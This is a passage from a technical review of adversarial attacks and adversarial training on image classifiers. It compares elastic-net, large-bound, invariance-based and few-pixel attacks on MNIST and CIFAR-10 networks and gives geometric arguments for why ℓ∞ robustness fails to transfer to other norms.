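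The other two terms are the ℓ1 distance and the squared ℓ2 distance. Their combination, known in statistics as an elastic net, tends to leave most pixels unchanged. With β at 0.01, the value that worked best, the ℓ1 penalty for changing a pixel by 0.001 is ten times the squared penalty. A change that small seldom helps the attack enough to offset the ℓ1 penalty, so the attack sets it to zero. For a change of 0.5, the squared penalty is fifty times the ℓ1 penalty, so the ℓ1 term hardly matters.

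Sharma and Chen never used the gradients of the defended network. They made the examples by attacking three undefended networks of the same architecture together, starting from 1,000 test digits, and then tried the results on the ℓ∞-trained one. The untargeted results were:

| Attack | Fooled | Mean ℓ1 | Mean ℓ2 | Mean ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
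| Elastic net, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| Elastic net, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| ℓ2 term only (β = 0), κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

At κ = 30, the elastic-net examples fool the defended network 94.5% of the time. In nearly every example, at least one pixel changes almost completely from black to white or white to black, which is about three times the training bound, but the total change is an eighth of PGD's in ℓ1 and less than a third in ℓ2. Removing the ℓ1 term by setting β to zero lowers the success rate to 71.3% at the same κ.

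The comparison is less fair to PGD than it looks. The smallest ε at which PGD reached its best success rate was 0.8, but a smaller one may have come close. The PGD attacks also had to transfer between networks. An attacker with access to the defended network needs a much smaller perturbation, and at ε = 0.4 such attacks left accuracies of 7% and 15%.

A more serious question is whether people would still read the original digit. Sharma and Chen call the visual distortion minimal, but they didn't have anyone label the pictures. The examples they print use κ = 10, where the mean ℓ2 length is 2.64 and the attack fools the network two times in five. The 94.5% success rate is for κ = 30, where the mean length is 4.19. Mądry and colleagues print digits with ℓ2 changes of up to 4 and remark that people would misclassify those too. Those changes came from a different attack and may look quite different,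 so the comparison is inconclusive, but people might also misread some of the digits that fooled the network at κ = 30. The κ = 10 result is safer to rely on, and its success rate of two in five is still well above the same network's failure rate of about one in ten within its training bound.

### Training at a larger bound

Sharma and Chen found that raising the training bound above 0.3 did not extend the MNIST network's protection. Trained and tested at 0.3, the network reached 91.14% adversarial accuracy. Trained and tested at 0.4, it reached only 11.35% on both adversarial and clean digits. It was evidently classifying every digit as 1, since 1,135 of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set are 1s. At 0.7 it scored 10.28%, which is the share of 7s. Sharma and Chen concluded that nobody could train this network successfully above 0.3.

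That conclusion was wrong. Shaeiri and colleagues reproduced the collapse and found that changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate did little to prevent it. They then took a network already trained at 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs (passes through the training data) at 0.4. The resulting network scored 98% on clean digits and 90% under PGD at 0.4. Raising ε gradually from zero worked equally well, giving 91%. Tramèr and colleagues also got 90%, after using a weaker attack for the first epoch only.

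Whether training succeeds seems to depend on the initial weights. Shaeiri and colleagues measured the adversarial loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones. For small ε, the loss along this line is convex, so gradient descent can follow it down. At ε = 0.4, the loss was not convex when training started from random weights, but it was close to convex when training started from a network already trained at ε = 0.3. Starting from a normally trained network didn't help.

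On CIFAR-10 the same recipe avoids a collapse but is expensive. The accuracies under a 200-step PGD attack were:

| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Continuing training up to a bound of 16/255 raises accuracy at that bound by 14 points and lowers clean accuracy by 12. Continuing to 32/255 makes the network unfit for ordinary use. Shaeiri and colleagues didn't tune these runs and left out the usual data augmentation in the last stage, so part of the drop in clean accuracy may be avoidable.

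*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for several training methods. With standard PGD training, raising the training bound from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 81% to 65% and raised accuracy under a strong gradient attack at 16/255 from 16% to 27%. TRADES, a popular method that trains a network to give similar outputs for a clean picture and its attacked version, did worse on every measure with the larger bound. Its accuracy under the 16/255 attack fell from 19% to 10%, even though the larger training bound matched the attack's.

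They blame a conflict in the training objective. In one of their examples, an attack of size 16/255 makes a picture of a frog look partly like a deer, but the network is still trained to classify it as a frog. To remove the conflict, they separate perturbations that keep the label a person would give from perturbations that change it. No one can label each attacked picture by hand during training, so they approximate the distinction.

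Up to 12/255, their training is conventional. Above that, it alternates between two kinds of step. In the first, the attack has to raise the loss while keeping down a learned measure of perceptual distance, so that the attacked picture should still look like the original, and the network learns to treat the two alike. In the second, the attack has no such restriction, and the network learns to match a blend of two predictions:

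$$\alpha\, f_\theta(x) + (1-\alpha)\, f_\theta(x + \hat{\delta})$$

where f_θ(x) is its prediction for the clean picture and f_θ(x + δ̂) its prediction for a version attacked with a bound at least as large as the training maximum. If the stronger attack produces something the network takes for a deer, the network may answer "partly deer" to the weaker one.

On a wide convolutional network, this method gave 85.3% clean accuracy, the same as the best earlier method in the comparison. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.2% to 58.0% at 8/255 and from 23.1% to 26.6% at 16/255. Clean accuracy no longer collapses, but the network still fails on about three in four images at the larger bound. Removing both special steps on a smaller network lowered clean accuracy by three points and slightly raised accuracy under the 16/255 attacks. The treatment of labels therefore mainly protects clean accuracy,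 and the gains at 16/255 must come from other parts of the method, such as the gradual increase in ε.

### When the right answer changes

Mądry and colleagues point out that every classifier must fail when ε is large enough. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey picture one label, so it can be right for only one class, which on MNIST means at most 11.35% of the test digits. They used this argument against an earlier paper that had claimed 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7. The attack in that paper must have been too weak to find the grey picture, which was within the allowed ε.

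Shaeiri and colleagues also found that training on MNIST appeared to succeed even at perturbation sizes of 0.5 and above, which they say should have been impossible.

A digit perturbed into a grey rectangle is not an adversarial example, because no one can still read it. With smaller perturbations, such as 0.3 or 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 or 16/255 on photographs, an attacker can't erase the picture but may still be able to change what people see in it. If so, scoring against the original label wrongly counts some answers past the training bound as failures, and counts some mistakes by networks trained at large bounds as successes.

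### Forty people and a set of altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues looked for such mistakes directly. They call an altered input x* an invariance-based example, relative to an original x that the classifier f labels correctly, if

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \leq \varepsilon$$

where 𝒪 is the label that people give, and people must still see some definite class in x*. This is an adversarial example in reverse: the right answer has changed, and the classifier has failed to notice.

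Their program makes these examples without a classifier. For a given test digit, it takes training digits with a different label and rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them to find the version closest to the test digit. It then moves each pixel of the test digit towards that version, as far as ε allows. The researchers made 100 altered digits this way at ε = 0.3 and 100 at ε = 0.4. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

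Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. The results were:

| Altered digits | Label changed |
|---|---|
| None (clean digits) | 0% |
| ε = 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The labellers were reliable on clean digits, since all of them gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The jump from 37% to 88% at 0.4 means the program misses many alterations that a person can find, so its figure at 0.3 may also be too low. At least one in five digits can be turned into a different digit without exceeding 0.3, the standard bound, and most probably can at 0.4.

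Tramèr and colleagues then measured how often networks matched the new human labels on pictures where people's labels had changed. At ε = 0.3, an undefended network matched them 33% of the time, and the ℓ∞-trained network never did. At 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%. These percentages rest on a few dozen pictures at most, but across networks trained at bounds from 0 to 0.4, matches also became less frequent as the bound grew. Even networks trained at bounds below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

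A certificate doesn't prevent this. Tramèr and colleagues took a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 can alter its correct answer. On their 100 digits altered by a program at 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. These results don't contradict the proof, which guarantees that the network's answer stays the same even when the correct answer changes.

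Ordinary testing on MNIST doesn't reveal the problem because the digits are centred and upright, so crude cues work better than they should. The number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8, and noise of 0.4 doesn't change it much. A network can rely on cues like this, pass the robustness test and ignore the strokes that matter to people. Training on rotated and shifted digits as well as noise made the networks' labels match people's more often, though at large bounds they still did worse than the undefended network.

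These results cast doubt on the success of training at 0.4. A network that keeps the original label on 90% of digits at that bound is probably wrong on some of the pictures that a person could make there. However, the results don't show that the network trained at 0.3 was right to change its answers past its own bound, because a ball can contain a picture with a new label without PGD finding it. Schott and colleagues found that the smallest ℓ2 changes that fooled this network were clearly visible but hard to make sense of, with little resemblance to another digit. That is only their impression, since nobody has had people label PGD's successes just past 0.3.

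No single value of ε fits all pictures, either. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which an ℓ2 change of length 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A network that ignores every change of that size will miss the pineapple, but noise may fool a network that doesn't. They also prove that finding a distance without this defect is as hard as solving the classification problem. If a distance placed every picture closer to the others in its class than to any picture outside it, one could store a single example per class and give each new picture the label of the nearest example.

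### Human labels on photographs

Addepalli and colleagues assume that changes of up to 8/255 never alter what people see in a CIFAR-10 picture. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* tests that assumption on a small scale, using the network that still led RobustBench in April 2026. Under AutoAttack, this network misclassifies 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629, rating their confidence in each label as high or low, and then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, labelled the attacked versions as a fourth participant.

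The three people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures on average, roughly 25% below their accuracy on the clean ones. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. If people also labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

The researchers called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, so the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else. The rest showed nothing recognisable. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

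The objection that the right answer has changed therefore applies to a little over a quarter of the network's failures at 8/255. The other 1,902 pictures are true adversarial examples, since people can still see what they show.

The estimate is rough. Only three people took part, all from the research team. The pictures are tiny, and the participants also misread more than one in ten of the clean versions, so the attacks did not cause all of their errors. The share of invalid pictures probably also depends on the network. Earlier work cited in the study found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, and the network tested here was the most robust of its time. An attack on a weaker network may need to change the object itself less.

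The study also extrapolates from hundreds of training runs to predict how robust accuracy grows with more computation and better synthetic data. Predicted accuracy levels off at about 90%, close to the human estimate. The researchers take the agreement as a sign that invalid pictures set the ceiling, but the human sample is so small that the agreement could be partly luck. They estimate that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

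At larger bounds, perturbations should change the true label of more pictures. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which noise of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10. How many of the network's errors this explains depends on the attack. Gradient attacks on a robust network tend to push the picture towards another class, while gradient-free random-search attacks mostly add patterns that leave the object recognisable. Addepalli and colleagues use random-search attacks at 16/255 for this reason. Against the best earlier defence in their comparison, two gradient-free attacks together cut accuracy from 85% to 31%, and AutoAttack cut it to 23%. If they are right that the object stays recognisable, most of the accuracy lost at twice the training bound comes from the network's mistakes rather than from changed labels. But they judged this by eye, and they also noticed that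 it varies with contrast. High-contrast pictures keep their label at 16/255 and beyond, while low-contrast ones can lose it at much smaller bounds.

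## Attack experiments that change as few pixels as possible

ℓ∞ training gives little protection against an attacker who changes only a few pixels but may change each of them by any amount. On MNIST the trained network seems to be even easier to fool than an undefended one. On CIFAR-10 it does slightly better, but ten well-chosen pixels still make it misclassify about nine pictures in ten.

### Why pixel counts are hard to minimise

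The ℓ0 distance counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient for PGD to follow. If an attack has changed a pixel by 0.4, reducing that change to 0.39 leaves the count the same. The count drops by one only when the change reaches exactly zero.

*Sparse-PGD* (2024) points out that the set of allowed pictures is also non-convex. If the attacker may change one pixel, a picture with a new top-left pixel is allowed, and so is one with a new bottom-right pixel, but their average is not allowed because it has two changed pixels. An ℓ∞ ball contains the average of any two of its members, so PGD can cross it in small steps. Under an ℓ0 limit, PGD can't take small steps straight from the first picture to the second, because every picture in between has two changed pixels.

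An attacker can't try every possible change to a few pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten of them, even before choosing their new colours.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) adapts PGD anyway. Its attack, called PGD₀, takes an ordinary gradient step on the whole image, keeps roughly the k pixels that have changed most, and resets the rest. This projection is exact and takes little compute, since it only requires sorting the pixels. But PGD₀ can still end up with a poor set of pixels, so the searches below mostly avoid gradients.

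Studies also differ in whether they count pixels or colour values. Each colour pixel has three values, so an attack on 24 pixels can change 72 values. The two counts are the same on MNIST because its images are greyscale.

### Searches that start with too many pixels

One early white-box method starts by allowing every pixel to change, then shrinks the allowed set. In each round, it runs an ℓ2 attack on the pixels still in the set. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributes to fooling the network. It removes the pixel with the smallest estimated contribution from the set and fixes it at its original value. When the ℓ2 attack fails, the method returns the last image that fooled the network.

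The Pointwise attack of Schott and colleagues needs only the network's predicted label. It turns random pixels fully black or white until the network misclassifies the image. It then restores the changed pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration only if the image stays misclassified, and stops when it can't restore any more.

Both searches can end with more changed pixels than necessary. Suppose changing pixel D alone would fool the network, and so would changing A, B and C together, but changing only two of those three would not. If the Pointwise attack has changed all four and happens to restore D first, the picture stays misclassified because of the other three. Restoring any of those would undo the misclassification, so the search ends with three changed pixels where one would have been enough. Schott and colleagues ran the attack ten times per picture to reduce this problem.

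### Evolving a single pixel

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched for a single pixel whose change would make the network misclassify an image. They used differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations. Each candidate specifies the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values.

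The search starts with 400 random candidates. Each generation, it makes 400 new ones by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third. (Su and colleagues print a plus sign where the usual formula has a minus, presumably by mistake.) If the three candidates have horizontal positions 12, 18 and 10, the new one has position 12 + 0.5 × (18 − 10) = 16, and the other four numbers follow the same rule. The search then compares each new candidate with one old candidate and keeps whichever gives the attacker's chosen class the higher probability. It stops once that probability passes 50%, or after 100 generations.

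Differential evolution needs the network's output probabilities but no gradients. It also works well when the objective has many local maxima, because its candidate solutions stay spread across the image. On the CIFAR-10 networks, an attack took between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations on average.

### Searches that combine single pixels

CornerSearch, the main attack of Croce and Hein, starts by changing one pixel at a time. It sets each pixel to each of the eight extreme colours, in which every channel is either 0 or 1. This makes 8,192 altered pictures for each CIFAR-10 image. On MNIST, it tries black and white. If one of these pictures fools the network, the search stops.

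Otherwise the program ranks the single-pixel changes by how far each one raises a wrong class's score relative to the original class. It makes one ranking per wrong class and one for any wrong class. Then it combines changes from the top N of a ranking, drawing the change at rank i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}$$

In the main comparison, N is 100, so each draw has a 1.99% chance of picking the top-ranked change and a 0.01% chance of picking the hundredth. For each ranking, the program tries 1,000 combinations of two pixels, then 1,000 of three, and so on up to 50. Each combination is drawn afresh, so a poor early choice doesn't limit later ones. The method evaluates pixels one at a time, so it may miss pairs that have little effect separately but a large effect together.

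Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, dropped the ranking. Their attack starts by setting k random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of them for pixels outside the set, gives the new pixels random extreme colours, and keeps the change only if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. It swaps many pixels at first and fewer later.

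Croce and Hein compared several attacks on undefended networks of one architecture, Network in Network. They counted pixels, with a change to any of the three colours counting once. The median numbers of changed pixels were:

| Search | Information used | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking set | Gradients | 44 | 11 |
| Pointwise, ten runs | Output only | 8 | 3 |
| CornerSearch | Class scores | 7 | 2 |

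The attacks with less information about the network changed fewer pixels, so gradients are evidently a poor guide to which pixels matter. These small pixel counts are consistent with a mathematical argument, covered in the next section, that changing about m + 1 coordinates is enough when there are m classes.

More recent attacks have tried to make gradients useful again. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

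$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta, \sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

where δᵢ is the change to the i-th of d input values and σ is a small positive number. If σ is 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The slope at 0.01 is about a thousand times steeper than at 0.5, so gradient descent removes small changes and leaves large ones nearly alone. The attack alternates between fooling the network and, once it has succeeded, reducing this sum. The formula counts colour channels separately. *Sparse-PGD* also uses gradients, but with a mask that marks which positions may change, and it can restrict the changes to groups of pixels as well as scattered ones.

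### One-pixel attacks on undefended networks

In the best-known result on sparse attacks, Su and colleagues pushed 68.36% of CIFAR-10 pictures into at least one wrong class by changing one pixel in each, averaged over three networks (68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53%). On ImageNet, they attacked 150 photographs and succeeded on 16.04%, but the network, AlexNet, classified only 57% of clean photographs correctly.

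None of these four networks was adversarially trained, so the experiment shows that ordinary networks can depend on a single pixel, but not whether robust training removes that dependence.

The 68% figure is also unusually high because Su and colleagues took their pictures from a version of the test set on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. That version contains 300,000 pictures, some of them rotated, blurred, cropped or given bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, the one-pixel attack succeeded on 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% of pictures.

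Su and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to cleaner pictures. The networks are more accurate and more confident on these, so a one-pixel change has to overcome a larger gap between the top label and the others. They also attacked only pictures that the networks had labelled correctly, whereas about one in seven of the Kaggle pictures had been mislabelled. That proportion is too small to explain much of the difference, because the success rates fell by 32 to 46 points. Small changes to the architecture of two of the networks may also have contributed.

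A random search supports the explanation that the Kaggle pictures are fragile. Repeatedly changing a random pixel to a random colour fooled two of the networks on 49.70% and 41.72% of the Kaggle pictures. Random search fooled the third network on 15.57%, and this was the only network where evolution accounted for most of the attack's success.

The lower figures agree with CornerSearch, which needed a median of two pixels on Network in Network. One pixel was therefore enough for fewer than half the pictures, and Su and colleagues succeeded with one pixel on 35% against the same type of network.

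### The ℓ∞-trained network on MNIST

Schott and colleagues directly attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. They compared it with an undefended network and with the binarized network, which first rounds every pixel to black or white.

| Measure | Undefended | Binarized | ℓ∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pixels to fool it | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Accuracy with up to 12 pixels changed | 19% | 38% | 0% |
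| Median pixels, random black and white noise | 44 | 44 | 13.5 |
| Median ℓ2 length to fool it | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Accuracy within ℓ2 length 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% |

They conclude that the changes needed to fool the ℓ∞-trained network are as small as for undefended networks in both ℓ0 and ℓ2. The ℓ∞-trained network was actually weaker in ℓ0, since it could be fooled by changing fewer than half as many pixels as the undefended one. Their conclusion is somewhat too harsh for ℓ2. The median ℓ2 length of the change needed rose only from 1.1 to 1.4, but at a length of 1.5 the ℓ∞-trained network still labelled 35% of digits correctly, against 8% for the undefended one.

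The gap between 9 and 4 pixels may be partly due to the attack. When Croce and Hein allowed 15 changed pixels, the Pointwise attack left an undefended network with 25.6% accuracy, but PGD₀ left it with 3.6%. A better attack might therefore have lowered the undefended network's median. The row for random noise is harder to dismiss, because no attack chose those pixels. Fooling the ℓ∞-trained network took less than a third as many scattered black and white dots as fooling the undefended one. ℓ∞ training on MNIST evidently did some harm, as the translation experiments of Engstrom and colleagues also suggested.

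The thresholds inside the ℓ∞-trained network can't be the whole reason. The binarized network also has a threshold at every pixel, yet attacks had to change slightly more pixels to fool it than to fool the undefended network.

### Gradients hide the weakness on MNIST

Croce and Hein tested the same MNIST network and several networks they had trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on 500 test pictures when the attacker could change up to 15 pixels on MNIST and up to 10 on CIFAR-10. SparseFool, another white-box attack, keeps the ℓ1 distance small to get sparse changes.

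| Attack | Undefended | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SparseFool | 41.2% | 96.0% | 85.0% |
| MNIST, PGD₀ | 3.6% | 60.0% | 34.0% |
| MNIST, Pointwise | 25.6% | 1.6% | 73.0% |
| MNIST, CornerSearch | 9.2% | 0.0% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, SparseFool | 57.0% | 57.6% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD₀ | 7.0% | 22.6% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Pointwise | 15.2% | 28.6% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-10, CornerSearch | 2.2% | 10.8% | 13.8% |

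On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network was the most robust of the three under the two attacks that use gradients, and the least robust under the two that do not. Testing with SparseFool alone would have put its accuracy at 96.0%, but CornerSearch fooled it on every picture.

The threshold filters in its first layer probably explain this. Below the threshold a filter's gradient is zero, so a small change to a black pixel has no effect on the output. A gradient attack therefore can't detect that turning the pixel fully white would have a large effect. CornerSearch turns the pixel white and measures the change in the output directly.

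The ℓ2 results of Schott and colleagues show the same problem. PGD with an ℓ2 limit needed a median perturbation length of 4.8 to fool the ℓ∞-trained network, and Mądry and colleagues had reported more than 5. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels, needed a median of 1.4.

ℓ2 training did better on MNIST. The ℓ2-trained network kept at least 34% accuracy under each of the four attacks, whereas the undefended and ℓ∞-trained networks each fell below 4% under at least one. An ℓ2 ball large enough to be useful on MNIST can contain a white dot, as the example of the stroke showed, so ℓ2 training may have exposed the network to larger changes in single pixels.

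### A small gain on CIFAR-10

In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results, ℓ∞ training helps slightly against sparse attacks, although they say it does not help. Under CornerSearch with ten pixels, the ℓ∞-trained network labelled 10.8% of pictures correctly (54 pictures), compared with 2.2% (11 pictures) for the undefended network. Higher clean accuracy does not explain the difference, since the ℓ∞-trained network had the lower clean accuracy, 79.90% compared with 88.38%. But the benefit is far too small to count as protection. Training directly on sparse attacks, which a later section discusses, raised accuracy under the attack to 46.0%.

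The ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 13.8%, only three points above the ℓ∞-trained one. Croce and colleagues later used Sparse-RS to attack a stronger ℓ2-trained network and an ℓ1-trained one. The networks kept 14.3% and 19.0% accuracy when the attack could change up to 24 pixels, and 36.6% and 61.7% when it could change only 24 colour values. The ℓ1-trained network gains the most accuracy from the stricter limit because changing 24 values moves the image an ℓ1 distance close to the bound used in its training, while fully changing 24 pixels can move it up to three times as far.

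Sparse-RS also found more errors than every white-box attack in that comparison. Judged by PGD₀ alone, the ℓ2-trained network would have appeared to keep 31.3% accuracy at 24 pixels, more than twice the true upper limit. Sparse-RS similarly lowered the measured accuracy of the defence that Schott and colleagues proposed for MNIST, which fits a separate generative model to each digit class. With 12 changed pixels, the Pointwise attack had left the defence's two versions with 69% and 77% accuracy on 100 digits, and Sparse-RS reduced this to 45% and 49%.

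These measurements are from 2018 to 2022, and the networks tested are much less robust at 8/255 than the current leaders. Newer attacks such as *σ-zero* and *Sparse-PGD* could only lower the figures, so the ℓ∞-trained networks that scored low would still score low. These results don't establish how well the current leaders would withstand sparse attacks.

### Why ℓ∞ training can concentrate weight on a few pixels

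A linear model offers one explanation for the harm on MNIST. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s. The model multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products to get a score. An ℓ∞ attacker with bound ε shifts every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which changes the score by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

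Adversarial training therefore favors a small sum of absolute weights. But an attacker who turns one black pixel white changes the score by that pixel's weight, however small the sum is.

Suppose two linear models separate the classes equally well, one with 100 weights of size 1 and the other with 10 weights of size 5. With ε at 0.25, an ℓ∞ attacker can move the first model's score by 25 and the second's by 12.5. ℓ∞ training therefore favours the second model, even though changing a single pixel by 1 can move its score by 5, compared with 1 for the first.

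Galloway and colleagues observed this kind of concentration. During adversarial training with the one-step FGSM attack, most weights shrank to nothing and the few that remained changed a lot. Under FGSM at ε = 0.25, the resulting model labelled 71% of digits correctly, while the undefended model got almost none right. They then turned a few pixels white at the positions with the most extreme weights. The adversarially trained model soon did no better than chance, while the undefended model held up well.

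The comparison may be unfair to the adversarially trained model, since the pixel positions were picked by inspecting weights like its own. A deep network also doesn't add up pixels as simply as a linear model does. Still, the linear case shows how training against one kind of attack can produce a weakness to the other, which is consistent with four pixels being enough on MNIST.

### Random swaps and a greedy attack on CIFAR-10

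Galloway and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues by randomly swapping pixel values within each picture, treating the colour channels separately. They compared it with an undefended network of the same architecture and with a network that had 0.4% as many parameters and was trained with strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small.

With 26% of the values swapped, the small network scored 63.1%, the ℓ∞-trained network 31.7% and the undefended version of the latter 15.4%. The ℓ∞-trained network therefore did twice as well as the undefended one, although the paper presents the result as a weakness of ℓ∞ training. The small network seems to have had PGD training too, so its lead can't be evidence against adversarial training in general, and may come from the weight decay or the simpler architecture.

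The test provides little evidence about sparse attacks. Swapping 26% of the values changes up to about 800 of 3,072, and those values aren't chosen to cause an error. The small network overtook the ℓ∞-trained one only when more than about 11% of the values were swapped, far above the 1% of pixels that CornerSearch was allowed to change.

A second test in the same study is closer to a real sparse attack. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) uses gradients to find the pair of values that most favours a chosen wrong class, sets both to their maximum, and repeats. When allowed to change 1% of the values, it reached the chosen class in 28.4% of attempts on the ℓ∞-trained network and 26.9% on the small weight-decay network. The successful attacks on the ℓ∞-trained network changed an average of about four values, or 0.14%. The weight-decay network's large advantage under random swaps nearly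 disappeared once an attacker chose the positions. Galloway and colleagues report no JSMA result for the undefended twin, so this test can't show whether ℓ∞ training helped.

### Can people see the changed pixels?

People can usually see the changed pixels. The attacks of Su and colleagues changed the altered pixel's colour values by about half of the full range on average. Croce and Hein describe the pixels that CornerSearch changes as clearly visible, because their colours rarely match the surroundings. The swapped values in the pictures of Galloway and colleagues are fairly easy to spot next to the original. Most of these pictures can still count as adversarial examples because a person would recognise the object, but the researchers judged this themselves and did not test it with a panel of viewers.

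Croce and Hein also built an attack that hides the changes. It computes how much each colour varies between a pixel and its two neighbours, once horizontally and once vertically, and takes the square root of the smaller standard deviation as σᵢⱼ for pixel i and channel j. The new value must have the form

$$y_{ij} = (1 + \lambda_i \sigma_{ij})\,x_{ij}, \qquad -\kappa \leq \lambda_i \leq \kappa$$

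where κ limits the strength of the change. In a patch of even colour, σᵢⱼ is zero and the pixel must stay as it is. The same holds along a perfectly horizontal or vertical edge, where a stray dot would stand out. All three channels of a pixel share one λᵢ, so the pixel gets lighter or darker but keeps roughly its colour.

For example, suppose a channel value of 0.5 lies between neighbours of 0.4 and 0.6 in both directions. The standard deviation is about 0.08, and its square root is about 0.29. With κ at 0.4, the value used on CIFAR-10, the channel can change by about 0.06, or 15 steps out of 255. This is about twice the usual ℓ∞ training bound, but far less than the 255 steps from black to white.

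ℓ∞ training helped a lot against these hidden changes. Croce and Hein allowed 100 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, and a version of PGD with these limits reduced accuracy to 27.6% for the undefended network and 50.4% for the ℓ∞-trained one. On MNIST, with 50 pixels, the figures were 49.2% and 88.2%. This is expected, because a sparse attack that keeps every change small stays in or close to the ℓ∞ ball. Attacks that defeat ℓ∞-trained networks with a handful of pixels have to change them a lot, so they usually leave visible dots.

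## Mathematical accounts of why protection does not carry over

Rotations, oversized perturbations and few-pixel changes all fool ℓ∞-trained networks with images that lie outside the training ball. Simple geometry shows that robustness inside the ball guarantees almost nothing outside it. Some researchers have gone further and argued, under assumptions that real images may not satisfy, that few-pixel adversarial examples exist for nearly every network or that robustness to one kind of change rules out robustness to another.

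### Balls inside an ℓ∞ ball

Suppose a network makes no error anywhere in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. For any change δ to the picture,

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \;\leq\; \sum_i |\delta_i|$$

The first inequality holds because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest change. The second holds because squaring the ℓ1 length gives the same sum of squares plus cross terms that are never negative. Any change with an ℓ2 or ℓ1 length of at most ε therefore lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. A larger ℓ2 or ℓ1 ball would not fit, because an attacker can put the entire change on one coordinate, where all three lengths are equal.

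On CIFAR-10, robustness to every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 guarantees robustness only to ℓ2 changes of up to 0.031, even though the longest change in the ℓ∞ ball has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. An ℓ2 guarantee has to hold in every direction, and the ℓ∞ ball extends the shortest distance along a single coordinate.

The usual ℓ∞ bounds all have ε below 0.5, and a ball that small misses some one-pixel changes to every picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of value v can change by as much as v or 1 − v, whichever is larger, and this maximum is never less than 0.5. For a black or white pixel it is 1, so if a picture contains such a pixel, no ℓ∞ ball with ε below 1 contains every one-pixel change to it.

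A network may classify inputs outside the ball correctly, but robustness inside the ball does not guarantee it. Consider a classifier that looks at one pixel, which is white in one class and black in the other, and compares its value with 0.5. It withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.5 but fails if an attacker recolours that pixel. It also fails under a one-pixel shift if the neighbouring pixel has the opposite colour. A classifier can therefore be perfectly robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.3 and have no robustness to single-pixel changes or translations.

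### Robustness in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together

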